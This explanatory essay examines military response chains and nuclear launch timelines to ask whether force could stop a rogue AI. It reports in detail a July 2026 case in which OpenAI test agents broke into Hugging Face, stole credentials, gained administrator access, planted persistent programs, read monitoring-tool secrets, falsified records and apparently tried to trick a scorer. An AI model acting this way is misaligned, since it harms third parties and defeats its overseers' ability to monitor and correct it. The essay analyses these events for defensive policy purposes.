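# How fast armed forces can act, and whether that is fast enough against automated threats

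## What happens between a warning and a military effect

Armed forces take anywhere from minutes to months to respond to a threat. A head of state can order a nuclear launch within minutes and fighter crews on alert can take off about as fast, while a large army needs weeks or months to assemble. These differences matter to a newer question in security policy, which is whether military force could stop a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. Such a system runs on physical machines that need electricity, cooling and network connections. Soldiers can in principle destroy or disconnect all of these. Whether they could do so in time depends on how long the steps between a warning and military action take.

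### The six steps of a response

A response chain is the series of steps between a threat and a military effect. It has six:

1. Detection. Somebody notices that something is wrong. A radar operator sees an aircraft that filed no flight plan.
2. Identification. Investigators find out who or what is attacking (attribution) and where it physically is (location). They trace a break-in at a bank to a criminal group, and then to the servers from which the group works.
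3. Decision. The people with the authority to act choose a response and approve it. A defense minister hears the lawyers and signs a strike order. Everyone whose approval the force needs before it may act belongs to the authorization chain.
4. Preparation. Ground crews fuel a bomber and load its weapons.
5. Travel. A cruise missile flying at 800 kilometers an hour needs an hour and a quarter to cover 1,000 kilometers.
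6. Effect. The target stops working. This can come well after the impact: if bombs cut the power line to a building with backup generators, the computers inside run on until the fuel is gone.

Military analysts usually divide the process differently. In 2018 the US Congress ordered a study of ways to give a president more time to decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The resulting paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the US government, was *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019). It divides any such decision into three phases. In the first, situation assessment, sensors raise a warning and analysts judge whether it is real. Two independent sources that rely on different physics, such as a radar and an infrared satellite, have to confirm a missile warning before analysts treat it as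 a viable threat. In the second phase, the development and evaluation of courses of action, planners draw up possible responses and the president weighs them with advisers. In the third, direction of the force, authenticated orders go to the crews.

Chambers and colleagues argue that decision-makers may spend much of the available time going back and forth between the first two phases, because a better grasp of the situation changes which responses fit it. Decision-makers may also end up not using nuclear weapons at all. Chambers and colleagues therefore reject the common picture of these phases as a straight, fast path to a launch.

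The response chain splits situation assessment into detection and identification. This hardly matters for a ballistic missile, since the sensors that see the launch can also show where it came from. But when someone breaks into a computer network, the alarm may come long before anyone knows who is behind it. The chain's six steps also continue past the launch order, where the nuclear scheme stops. An account of presidential decision time can naturally end there, because a missile crew has very little left to prepare once it receives the order. For most other forces, the slow part begins with the order. Even in the US nuclear arsenal, the bombers were not on alert in 2019 and needed time to get ready.

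Air forces have their own six-step sequence, the "kill chain", which the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. It is used in a campaign already under way, with an enemy to look for and rules of engagement (the directives on when and how forces may fight) in place. A government facing a rogue AI would probably have neither at the start. The assessment step is still relevant, because if the attack did not work, planners have to choose the same target again or pick another, and repeat much of the chain. The effect step therefore ends only when someone confirms that the target has stopped. The Air Force warns that this confirmation can lag behind the fighting, because it depends on collecting and analyzing intelligence.

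### The arithmetic of delay

The total time T is the sum of the six step times if each step waits for the one before it. When some steps run in parallel, T is the time taken by the slowest sequence of dependent steps.

In an example with invented numbers, an AI has seized 100 machines and the military response takes 16 hours: 1 for detection, 6 for identification, 3 for decision, 4 for preparation, 1 for travel and 1 for effect. If the air base starts arming its aircraft at the first alarm instead of waiting for the order, the 4 hours of preparation overlap with the 9 hours of identification and decision, and the total falls to 1 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 12 hours. Faster identification would then shorten the response further, but faster preparation would not, because the aircraft are already armed when the order arrives.

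The delay matters more if the threat grows meanwhile. Suppose it doubles every d hours. A response that takes T hours leaves room for T/d doublings, so it meets a threat 2^(T/d) times larger than the one that set it off. With a doubling time of 4 hours, also invented, the example comes out like this:

| Response | Total time | Growth | Machines at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps one after another | 16 hours | 2^4 = 16 times | 1,600 |
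| Preparation starts at the first alarm | 12 hours | 2^3 = 8 times | 800 |
| The same, with preparation cut to 2 hours | 12 hours | 8 times | 800 |
| Preparation starts at the first alarm, identification cut to 3 hours | 9 hours | 2^2.25 ≈ 4.8 times | about 480 |

If a threat doubles every d hours, responding d hours sooner halves the threat the force faces. Defenders who can cope with a threat up to k times its original size have d × log₂(k) hours to respond. With a tenfold limit and a 4-hour doubling time, the deadline is about 13 hours, which the 12-hour response meets and the 16-hour one misses.

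Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without human help, show how widely d can vary. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds after its release in January 2003 and infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. An earlier worm, Code Red, doubled about every 40 minutes, according to a slide presentation on the Slammer outbreak, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*. A ten-minute delay would have let Code Red grow by about a fifth in its early phase, whereas Slammer's spread was essentially over in that time.

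The formula 2^(T/d) describes only the early phase of a spread, and beyond that it is an upper limit. For Slammer, seventy doublings in ten minutes would give about 10^21 infected machines, far more than exist. The worm's growth fitted the simple curve for only about the first 40 seconds, after which it ran short of network capacity and of computers left to infect. Slammer's speed is also a poor guide to how fast an AI could spread, because the whole worm fitted into a 404-byte packet and could run on ordinary servers, whereas a large AI model can take up hundreds of gigabytes and needs specialized chips.

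Running steps in parallel creates risks. A crew that arms its aircraft before anyone has identified the target may load the wrong weapons, and a leader who has a force standing ready may feel pushed to use it. Chambers and colleagues describe two opposite errors that come from deciding in a hurry. Leaders may misread the situation and order an attack that is unjustified or ineffective, or they may lack confidence in what they have learned and miss the chance to act when it would have helped. Speeding up the other steps leaves more time for the decision, which guards against both errors.

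### Doing some of the work beforehand

Armed forces shorten the chain mainly by moving parts of it to before the crisis. Four terms describe how much they have moved.

Alert is a state in which a crewed and armed force can act within a stated number of minutes or hours. NATO's glossary, *AAP-06* (2019), defines "ground alert" as a status in which aircraft are serviced and armed, with crews ready to take off within a short set time after a mission order, usually 15 minutes. The glossary also uses "alert state" for a general level of preparedness, from ALPHA up to DELTA, with no number of minutes attached. People and machines on alert can do little else while they wait.

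Readiness time is the longest a unit may take from receiving an order to being ready to move. It applies to existing, trained forces that are going about their ordinary business. Under the NATO Force Model, member states put national troops at the disposal of the alliance, which sorts them into three tiers by readiness time: 0 to 10 days, 10 to 30 days, and 30 to 180 days.

Mobilization means calling up, equipping and moving forces that are not ready in peacetime, so a country that has to mobilize is building part of its force after the crisis has begun. Under the US doctrine in *Joint Mobilization Planning* (2010), mobilization includes activating reservists, bringing the National Guard (troops who normally serve under state governors) into federal service, keeping soldiers past the end of their terms, and expanding training bases and arms production.

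The fourth term, pre-delegation, means that a superior gives a lower commander permission in advance to act during a crisis without asking. The U.S. Air Force, for example, routinely passes the authority to engage down to aircrews once the overall commander has approved the day's planned air missions. In most military operations, a president likewise sets objectives and leaves the execution to commanders. Nuclear weapons are the main exception. Chambers and colleagues note that a president can in theory delegate their release, but the system expects the president to authorize a specific course of action in unusual detail.

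In the arithmetic above, pre-delegation shortens the decision step by hours, but someone has to decide earlier, with less information, about a situation that may not turn out as imagined. This is tolerable for an attack by foreign aircraft, because air forces know fairly well what one looks like. An order for responding to a rogue AI would be much harder to write. It would have to state what evidence is enough, which machines a commander may strike, and in whose territory.

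### Why published times are too short

The times that governments and air forces publish usually cover only preparation and travel, and often just one of the two. Readiness time runs from the order until the unit is ready to leave, so it excludes detection, identification and decision. It also excludes travel, as the alliance's glossary specifies: "It does not include transit time." A brigade at ten days' readiness can therefore meet its target and still be in its barracks on the tenth day, a continent away from the fighting. Similarly, a 15-minute ground alert time covers only the period until the aircraft takes off.

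Measuring this way makes sense because a commander can rehearse and time the loading of aircraft and promise a result, but can't promise how long a cabinet will take to decide or how long investigators will need to find an attacker. The published figures therefore don't cover the whole response, because they leave out the steps that are hardest to predict.

Planning is the other omission. Air forces assign aircraft to targets through an air tasking order, which normally covers 24 hours of operations. U.S. Air Force staff usually spend 72 to 96 hours developing each order, and during a campaign about five orders are at different stages at once. A strike that takes two hours from takeoff to impact may therefore depend on three or four days of staff work, and on years of earlier intelligence collection and target study. In the most urgent cases, nuclear forces would also rely on earlier planning,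 using options that U.S. Strategic Command, the headquarters for nuclear operations, drew up and refined in peacetime.

Air forces can also hit targets that turn up during an operation. Doctrine calls these dynamic targets, as distinct from deliberate ones, which planners studied and approved beforehand. Crews may have only minutes to deal with a dynamic target, so the U.S. Air Force advises its commanders to work on several steps at once. Acting this quickly takes a great deal of earlier planning. Air forces have to put aircraft on ground alert, arrange tankers to refuel them, agree on map references and estimate where targets are likely to appear.

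According to the Air Force, buildings can be dynamic targets and vehicles can be deliberate ones. For example, a data center, a building that houses large numbers of servers, never moves, but if nobody studied it before the crisis, planners must find out from scratch which hall holds the machines, where the power comes in, and who works there at night.

### What the target could be

AI-controlled infrastructure means data centers, networks, power systems or machines that an AI system is running against their owners' will. The phrase covers at least three quite different targets.

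The simplest case is an AI that takes over the data center where its developer runs it and locks out the staff. The target is then one building at a known address. As long as the AI cannot copy itself elsewhere, it has a fixed number of machines, so the doubling formula does not apply. The owner may also be able to cut the power without military help.

An AI with money or stolen accounts could instead use cloud companies' servers, which are rented out by the hour. It might run on a few dozen servers in each of thirty data centers, next to the servers of banks and hospitals. Bombing one data center would leave most of the AI running and destroy a great deal of other people's property. US commanders must treat a target as "sensitive" when the expected harm to civilians and their property passes a national threshold, which brings more senior officials into the authorization chain. If the cloud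 company can tell which accounts belong to the AI, it could close them far sooner than an air force could act.

The hardest case is an AI running on hijacked servers and computers in offices, universities and homes across dozens of countries. The machines' addresses would change while investigators were listing them, and each country has its own authorization chain. The effect of a partly successful operation may not last, either. Suppose a coordinated operation disables 99 percent of the machines, and the AI on the remaining 1 percent spreads as before, again with an invented doubling time of 4 hours. It would be back to its former size in about 27 hours.

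## How long the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI agents ran before it was understood

A case from July 2026 shows how long people can take to work out what is happening to them, which invented numbers cannot show. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI models could attack software. The models ran as agents, meaning that they worked through tasks on their own by running commands and using software tools. Hundreds of the agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI realized that the intruders were its own about nine days after the first command on a Hugging Face machine. Both companies later published timelines detailed enough to time most steps of the response.

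### Two and a half days inside Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents first tried to fetch material from Hugging Face on 8 July. They had inferred that the site might hold data and solutions for their test tasks. By 10 July they had working access keys for 14 Hugging Face users.

The break-in came on Saturday 11 July. An agent uploaded a file that caused a Hugging Face server to return some of its internal settings three minutes later, at 04:38 UTC. After another 26 minutes, passwords for Hugging Face's systems were on a message board that the agents shared. The first command on a Hugging Face machine ran at 16:07.

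OpenAI says the agents went from one compromised machine to administrator access across several clusters (groups of servers managed as a unit) in under 13 hours. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's own account, reports that a stolen credential gave them access to several clusters at 22:43 that evening, 6 hours and 36 minutes after the first command. OpenAI's longer figure also includes gaining control of the underlying servers in further clusters, which the agents did early on 12 July. By 00:50 on Monday 13 July, they were downloading Hugging Face's source code.

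The last action investigators recovered took place at 14:14 that Monday, after Hugging Face's staff had cut the network access. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) estimates that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside the company's systems. Hugging Face's staff reconstructed about 17,600 actions, including the groundwork on other companies' machines from 9 July onward.

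Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents communicated on the message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, most of them by the afternoon of 11 July. The doubling formula does not fit this growth, because the agents did not copy themselves. OpenAI launched them in batches, and new agents found the board.

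It is unclear how much credit the defenders deserve for ending the attack. A large share of the agents stopped early on 12 July, more than a day before Hugging Face cut the connection, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. The number of actions fell by about half, from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July, according to noze.

### When the victim noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. If so, the staff did not notice the intrusion for about two days, then cut it off less than 15 hours after noticing it.

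Hugging Face's AI-based tools had recognized the wider attack sooner by connecting several weak signals, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. But the system did not rate the alert as critical, so it did not immediately page the engineer on call. Hugging Face says it lost valuable response time because of this mistake. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

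The agents happened to break in on a Saturday. Leaving a correct alarm unread in a queue is a familiar kind of failure, and an unread alarm does not count as detection.

Working out what the agents had done was also slow, because the attack left over 17,000 recorded events, too many to read by hand, and the agents had encoded much of what they sent. Noze reports that an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets. Hugging Face's staff first gave the logs to commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Hugging Face estimates that this let them do in hours what would usually take days.

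Hugging Face still did not know who had attacked it. The disclosure of 16 July said that the model behind the agents was unknown and that the company had reported the incident to law enforcement. By then, five days after the break-in, it had expelled the intruder, closed the holes and begun to replace its passwords. A company can do this without identifying the attacker because it only has to find and remove the intruder's access to its own network, but an air force needs to know where the attacking machines are.

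### When the operator noticed

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity in the company's research systems. The agents that set it off were attacking OpenAI's infrastructure, and nobody yet saw a connection with Hugging Face.

Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. Meanwhile, at 14:43, the agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. At 15:59 they gained full control of an underlying server, and at 17:34 one agent solved the task OpenAI had originally set it.

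OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face on 20 July, partly by luck. Its staff found Hugging Face passwords among the files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because an attacker had used them, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against* (Willison, 2026), which reconstructs the events from OpenAI's talk at a security conference. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Each company had held part of the evidence for days. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July.

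Even then, OpenAI took more than a week to stop everything. Its staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models mainly responsible. On 25 July the company halted all training and use of the main model. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family. OpenAI had missed this checkpoint at first even though it owned the machines, had the records of what ran on them and needed nobody's permission to act.

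| Step | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | About two days | Nearly eight days from the first command at Hugging Face, and then through an alert about something else |
| Identification | Attacker still unknown on 16 July | 12 to 36 hours from the alert to the link with Hugging Face |
| Decision and preparation | Less than 15 hours, including the cut itself | 5 hours 34 minutes from the alert to the first stops |
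| Travel | Next to none | Next to none |
| Effect | 13 July | 19 July for the first runs, 29 July for the last known checkpoint |

Both companies took days to notice the attack and trace it, then hours to decide and act. Travel was the only step that fit into minutes, because the responders were typing commands into systems they controlled. The later steps would take quite different shares of the time for a bomber crew, but the days spent noticing and tracing the attack would still come first.

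OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. On 27 June its monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced this to the same kind of test and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had knocked out an internal service, another investigation found that agents had gained administrator rights there. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the tests on 7 July, one day before the search for Hugging Face material began. No one both saw the signals together and was responsible for assessing them. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp the significance of the messages between agents.

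The reason for the intrusion took longest to work out. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. On 26 August, 46 days after the break-in, Wijk and colleagues reported that the agents seemed mainly to be looking for information on how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. A government deciding whether to use force would want to know an attacker's aim much sooner, and in the first days it would have had to guess.

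### What carries over to a military response

The agents were trying to pass a test, not to survive a military response or any attempt to shut them down permanently. The models ran on OpenAI's computers and OpenAI could switch them off, so nobody had to find a hidden data center or ask a foreign government for permission to enter it. The two companies also shared information voluntarily, and investigators could read tens of thousands of messages the agents had left behind.

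Some of the agents' behavior would have been hard to deal with in an opponent with other aims. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that they set up programs across 11 Hugging Face servers that could return after staff deleted individual copies. About 7 percent of the agent transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small-scale falsifications, which the agents made to fool the scorer. An AI that falsified its records to mislead investigators would presumably have slowed identification further.

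The detection times in the table may exaggerate how long it would take to notice an attack with obvious effects. The agents did little visible damage: the only customer content they reached at Hugging Face was five datasets of test material, and the site kept running. An AI that shut down a power grid would get attention within minutes. The identification times, however, are probably too short for a hostile attack, because engineers could notice a blackout without knowing which computers were responsible.

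If a government had wanted to hit the machines behind the intrusion on 12 July, the trail from Hugging Face would have led it to the agents' base, a rented server belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal who had no part in the test. Bombing the building that housed the server would have harmed bystanders and left the models running. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asks readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company, and thinks the result would have been an international crisis. Until 20 July, Hugging Face had no way to rule out that the model came from a Chinese company.

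### How late governments learn

The victim reported the July intrusion to police within five days, without naming a suspect. In another case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

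Some American states have set deadlines for reporting critical AI safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act will give large AI developers 72 hours once it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by The Paypers, a payments industry news site. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days, but if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

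These periods begin when the developer learns of the incident. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July and a 15-day one on 4 August. By those dates the agents had been out of Hugging Face's systems for 10 and 22 days. OpenAI made its public statement on 21 July, before either date, so a deadline would not have sped anything up. The July events also probably would not have counted as a critical safety incident, since nobody came to physical harm. The reports go to state agencies, so they would not have helped Australia.

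Such laws can give regulators a record of what went wrong, and a developer that faces fines may check its own alerts more carefully. But the laws are far too slow to warn armed forces. Even the 24-hour rule allows nearly twice the time the agents needed to get from one machine to administrator access across several clusters.

### Stopping within 35 seconds

OpenAI has since sped up the last step, shutting down jobs after a halt order. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of the order. On 19 July the order came more than five hours after the alert, and the alert came almost eight days after the first command at Hugging Face. A faster halt would not have shortened either delay. It would have sped up the slow shutdown that followed, but only if staff knew which jobs to stop, and the checkpoint they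 found on 29 July suggests they did not have a complete list.

Halting a model's output also leaves in place whatever the model has already done. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, written for outside developers about a related safeguard, warns that an action may be complete before the monitoring flags it, and that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions. On 19 July, for example, agents running on a different model came across key material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems, and used it to regain administrator access.

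OpenAI's new rule on when to pause suspicious activity would probably have saved more time. The company now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior. If the teams it pages cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, it expects them to pause the activity. This is a form of pre-delegation, and it reverses the burden of proof. Responders on 27 June had doubts about a suspicious run but let it continue, and the new rule would have had them pause it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate afterward, knowing what to look for.

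Pausing on suspicion is reasonable when a false alarm loses a few hours of research, but it would be reckless for an air force to strike on suspicion, because its false alarms would kill people in the wrong building.

A central halt also cannot reach software that has left its owner's machines. The Slammer worm ran on other people's servers from the start, and nobody could shut it down centrally. It doubled every 8.5 seconds, so it could grow about 17-fold in 35 seconds. It spread in ten minutes, a third of the time OpenAI now gives its staff to decide whether an alarm is real.

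## Nuclear launch as a decision in minutes

The United States keeps up to 400 nuclear missiles in underground silos, with crews who can fire them within minutes of an order. The silos are easy for an enemy to find and target. If Russian missiles were on their way, the president could wait for them to land and retaliate with the weapons that survived, or fire the silo missiles while the Russian ones were still in the air. Strategists call the second option launch under attack. It requires everything from detection to launch to happen within the flight time of the enemy's missiles, which is about 30 minutes from Russia.

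### Minute by minute

Infrared satellites watch the whole Earth for the heat of rocket engines. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of the system, told the NZ Herald that the satellites would spot a missile rising from North Korea within a minute. The data go straight to warning crews in Colorado and Nebraska and to the Pentagon's command center. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018), Blair writes that the crews have three minutes from the first sensor reports to judge whether North America is under attack. Radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain would pick up the missiles about ten minutes after launch, according to Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* (2025), a study of US launch authority.

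Meanwhile, officers at the Pentagon set up an emergency conference. In a slowly developing crisis they would add increasingly senior officials and connect the president last, but in a massive surprise attack they would probably connect the president at once. The head of U.S. Strategic Command explains the options to the president, in as little as 30 seconds according to Blair. Other advisers may speak if they are on the line, but Blair reports that in exercises and real incidents they often failed to join in time, which sometimes left only the president and the head of Strategic Command.

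A president who decides to launch picks an option and reads out a code from a plastic card, nicknamed the "biscuit", to prove their identity. The command center then takes one or two minutes to turn the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters and send it to the crews. Five crews of two officers each control a squadron of 50 missiles. They compare the codes in the message with codes in their safes, enter the number of the strike plan and turn their keys together. Two crews are enough to launch, so six of the ten officers could refuse without stopping the launch. The missiles can leave about two minutes after the order arrives, and nobody can call them back.

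| Minutes after the Russian launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites have spotted the missiles |
| 4 | Warning crews give a first assessment |
| 10 | Radars pick up the missiles |
| 13 | Crews give a second assessment with radar data, if this again takes three minutes |
| 23 to 25 | Last moment for the president's order |
| 30 | Warheads land |

The deadline for the launch order depends on what counts as a successful launch. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) puts the launch sequence at five minutes or more, so the order must come by minute 25 at the latest. But the incoming warheads could still endanger a missile just above its silo. A 1975 report from the research organization RAND, published by the National Security Archive (2019), found that the missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. If they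 must reach that altitude to be safe, the deadline moves to minute 23.

American missiles would then need nearly another 30 minutes to reach Russia, so the whole response chain takes about an hour.

These times apply when the system is working. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on nuclear communications cites an estimate that it consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Hayes (2026), in *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, argues that Strategic Command's methods for estimating reliability may give commanders false confidence that the system would work as planned during an attack.

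### Why estimates of the president's share differ

Analysts estimate that the president would have between two and twelve minutes to decide. The lowest estimate comes from Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, an interactive timeline for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Lewis subtracts the time needed to establish that an attack is under way, including the check for a false alarm, and the time needed to launch, which leaves the president "at best 2-3 minutes" to weigh the options. An earlier version of the timeline gave four minutes, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Counting down to midnight with the president* (2016).

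The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on nuclear command subtracts much the same steps and estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes. That time includes absorbing the information and reviewing the options, whereas Lewis counts only the time left for weighing them. A president who had nine minutes and spent six hearing what was happening would have three left to think, so both estimates could be right about the same attack.

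The time available also depends on whether the president waits for the radars or accepts weaker evidence. In the table, a conference that starts on satellite data alone has 21 minutes, from minute 4 to minute 25, to reach the president, explain the situation and get a decision. If everyone waits for the second assessment and wants the missiles at a safe height, the conference has 10 minutes, from minute 13 to minute 23.

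Blair's figures vary too. He told The Japan Times (2017) that the president would have at most ten minutes, and in early 2018 he wrote that it could be six or less in some high-threat situations. Brown's issue brief for the Nuclear Threat Initiative quotes a 2012 commission that put the maximum at twelve. All of these figures are estimates, since no president has ever gone through the sequence during a real attack.

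Missiles from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 15 minutes. With the same four minutes for a first assessment and five for the launch, only six remain to reach the president, give the briefing and make the decision. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* explains that coastal radars watch for such missiles. These radars might detect them sooner than the ten minutes in the table. If they did not, the second assessment would come two minutes before impact, too late to launch anything. Submarine missiles are also well suited to killing the president, and Chambers and colleagues consider an attack on the national leadership the most worrying threat to decision time.

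### What makes the chain fast, and how much of it would help against an AI

In the late 1940s Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers, expected to need 40 to 45 days to go to war. By 1957 it needed two hours, Knight-Boyle reports. The later gains came from doing nearly everything in advance except making the decision to launch.

The satellites detect launches quickly because they look for the heat of a large rocket engine, which few other events on Earth resemble. A rogue AI gives off no such signal, and a data center under its control would look like any other from outside, including in its power use. The signs would be in logs and network traffic, among many harmless oddities, and even a correct alarm can fail to wake the engineer on call, as happened at Hugging Face.

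Planners also write the strike options years ahead. They choose targets, match weapons to them and have lawyers review the result, which goes into a "black book" that a military aide carries near the president. After Jimmy Carter complained that the plans were too dense, planners cut the book down to a short list of choices. They also keep the targets current, removing a silo if Russia dismantles it. Strategic Command can draw up a new option during a crisis, but Blair estimates that this could take hours to days. Planners could prepare similar options for the world's largest data centers, whose addresses are known, but not for computers that an AI had only recently hijacked.

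Each silo missile stores its wartime targets in memory, and a crew can switch the missile to them almost at once. This works because enemy silos and bases stay in place, unlike an AI that moves between rented servers.

How much alert crews contribute shows in the bombers, which belong to the same arsenal and obey the same president. In peacetime they carry no nuclear weapons. Loading them takes 12 to 24 hours, and flying to the borders of the target country takes another eight or so, by Blair's figures. That makes 20 to 32 hours, against less than five minutes to get the silo missiles off the ground. The missile crews would be equally ready during an AI crisis, but with a weapon that would destroy the city around the data center. (Nuclear explosions at the edge of space, which could disable electronics over a wide area, are a separate proposal.)

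The chain is also fast because one person decides. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and nobody else, including Congress and the secretary of defense, has to agree. This arrangement, called presidential sole authority, began as a way to prevent nuclear use, because President Truman wanted to keep the decision away from overeager officers. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the army chief of staff wrote that a third bomb was not to be released over Japan without the president's express authority. In 1948 the National Security Council made the president's control formal policy. Speed became the main argument for sole authority only later, once Soviet missiles could arrive in half an hour.

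Some presidents authorized commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, a practice called pre-delegation. In 1956 Eisenhower allowed air defense forces to use them against bombers attacking the United States, and in 1959 he let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they could not reach him in time. Standing orders also provided for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Lyndon Johnson revised those orders in 1968 because his advisers thought the risk too great. The last formal authority of this kind appears to have ended in 1992. By then better warning and communications had removed much of the need for it, and Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that the risks had come to outweigh the benefits.

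A president could use sole authority against a rogue AI, but the order would probably go through more slowly than a response to a missile warning. When a missile warning reaches the president, everyone in the conference already knows why nuclear weapons are under discussion. If the president calls the Pentagon without such a warning, Kehler expects the officers there to ask what is happening and to bring in other officials. They would want to know whether vital national interests are at stake and whether the strike is lawful, meaning necessary, aimed at a military target and proportionate in its harm to civilians. An order to fire a nuclear missile at a data center would raise all these questions.

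### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, American warning computers showed some 200 Soviet missiles in flight because someone had wrongly loaded a training tape (McDonnell, 2018, *Prove It*). A watch officer had at most half an hour, the flight time of real missiles, to judge the warning. Before anyone woke the president, he concluded that the attack was not real.

In 1980 a 46-cent computer chip failed and caused a false warning of a Soviet attack. President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a call in the middle of the night about 220 missiles from Soviet submarines, then a second call that put the number at 2,200. He was getting ready to phone Carter, and wondering how to convince a groggy president that the attack was real, when he learned in a third call, a few minutes after the second, that it was a false alarm. Blair, who heard this from Brzezinski, dates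 it to 1979, but the chip he blames failed in 1980. In both years the fault was in the computers rather than the sensors, so officers could compare their screens with what the satellites and radars had detected.

The Soviet alarm of 1983 came from a satellite, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had to judge it by how plausible it seemed. Soviet officials had 23 minutes to decide whether to retaliate, according to Connecticut Public's *In Renewed Focus On Nuclear Deterrence, Nonproliferation Expert Recalls A Close Call* (2016). Within that time, Petrov told his superiors that he believed the warning was a mistake, because the system was new and only partly tested, and because it showed just five missiles when Soviet doctrine expected an American attack to be overwhelming. Investigators later found that sunlight and clouds over Montana and North Dakota had caused the satellite's false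 alarm, as Reader Supported News' *What Trump Doesn't Understand About Nuclear War* relates. Petrov's argument about the small number of missiles would have failed in the two American cases, where the screens showed hundreds or thousands.

In January 1995 Russia's warning system reacted to a Norwegian-American research rocket carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase for ordering a nuclear launch. Within minutes the rocket's path showed it was flying away from Russia.

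Correcting a far simpler mistake has taken officials longer than a launch decision allows. In 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency pushed the wrong button and told the whole state that a ballistic missile was on its way. The military had detected nothing, but the agency took 38 minutes to withdraw the alert by text message, longer than a missile takes to fly from Russia.

Blair writes that none of the Cold War alarms reached an American president. In the decade before 2018, however, officers several times notified presidents of possible attacks that turned out to be false alarms. They did so because more countries were testing missiles, which gave the crews more launches to judge.

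People caught these errors because they had a second source or a good idea of what an attack should look like. Governments have studied each other's missile forces for decades, but they have seen very few AI systems act against their operators. An officer who saw signs of a rogue AI would therefore have little to compare them with.

### The dispute over speed

A president who receives a warning has to choose between launching and waiting without knowing whether the warning is real. Let p be the probability that it is real, B the additional harm from waiting if it is real, and C the harm from launching if it is false. Launching has the lower expected harm only if pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C/(B + C). If a mistaken launch is 99 times as bad as waiting through a real attack, the president should launch only when more than 99 percent sure.

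Critics of launch under attack believe that it would gain the United States little. Blair argues that submarines can hide at sea and wait months for an order, so the United States would lose little by absorbing the attack first. He wants to give up both the launch option and the silo missiles. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations in which hundreds of the silo missiles survive a first strike. William Odom, a White House staff member and early critic, pointed out in 1979 that the American missiles would hit Soviet silos that were already empty.

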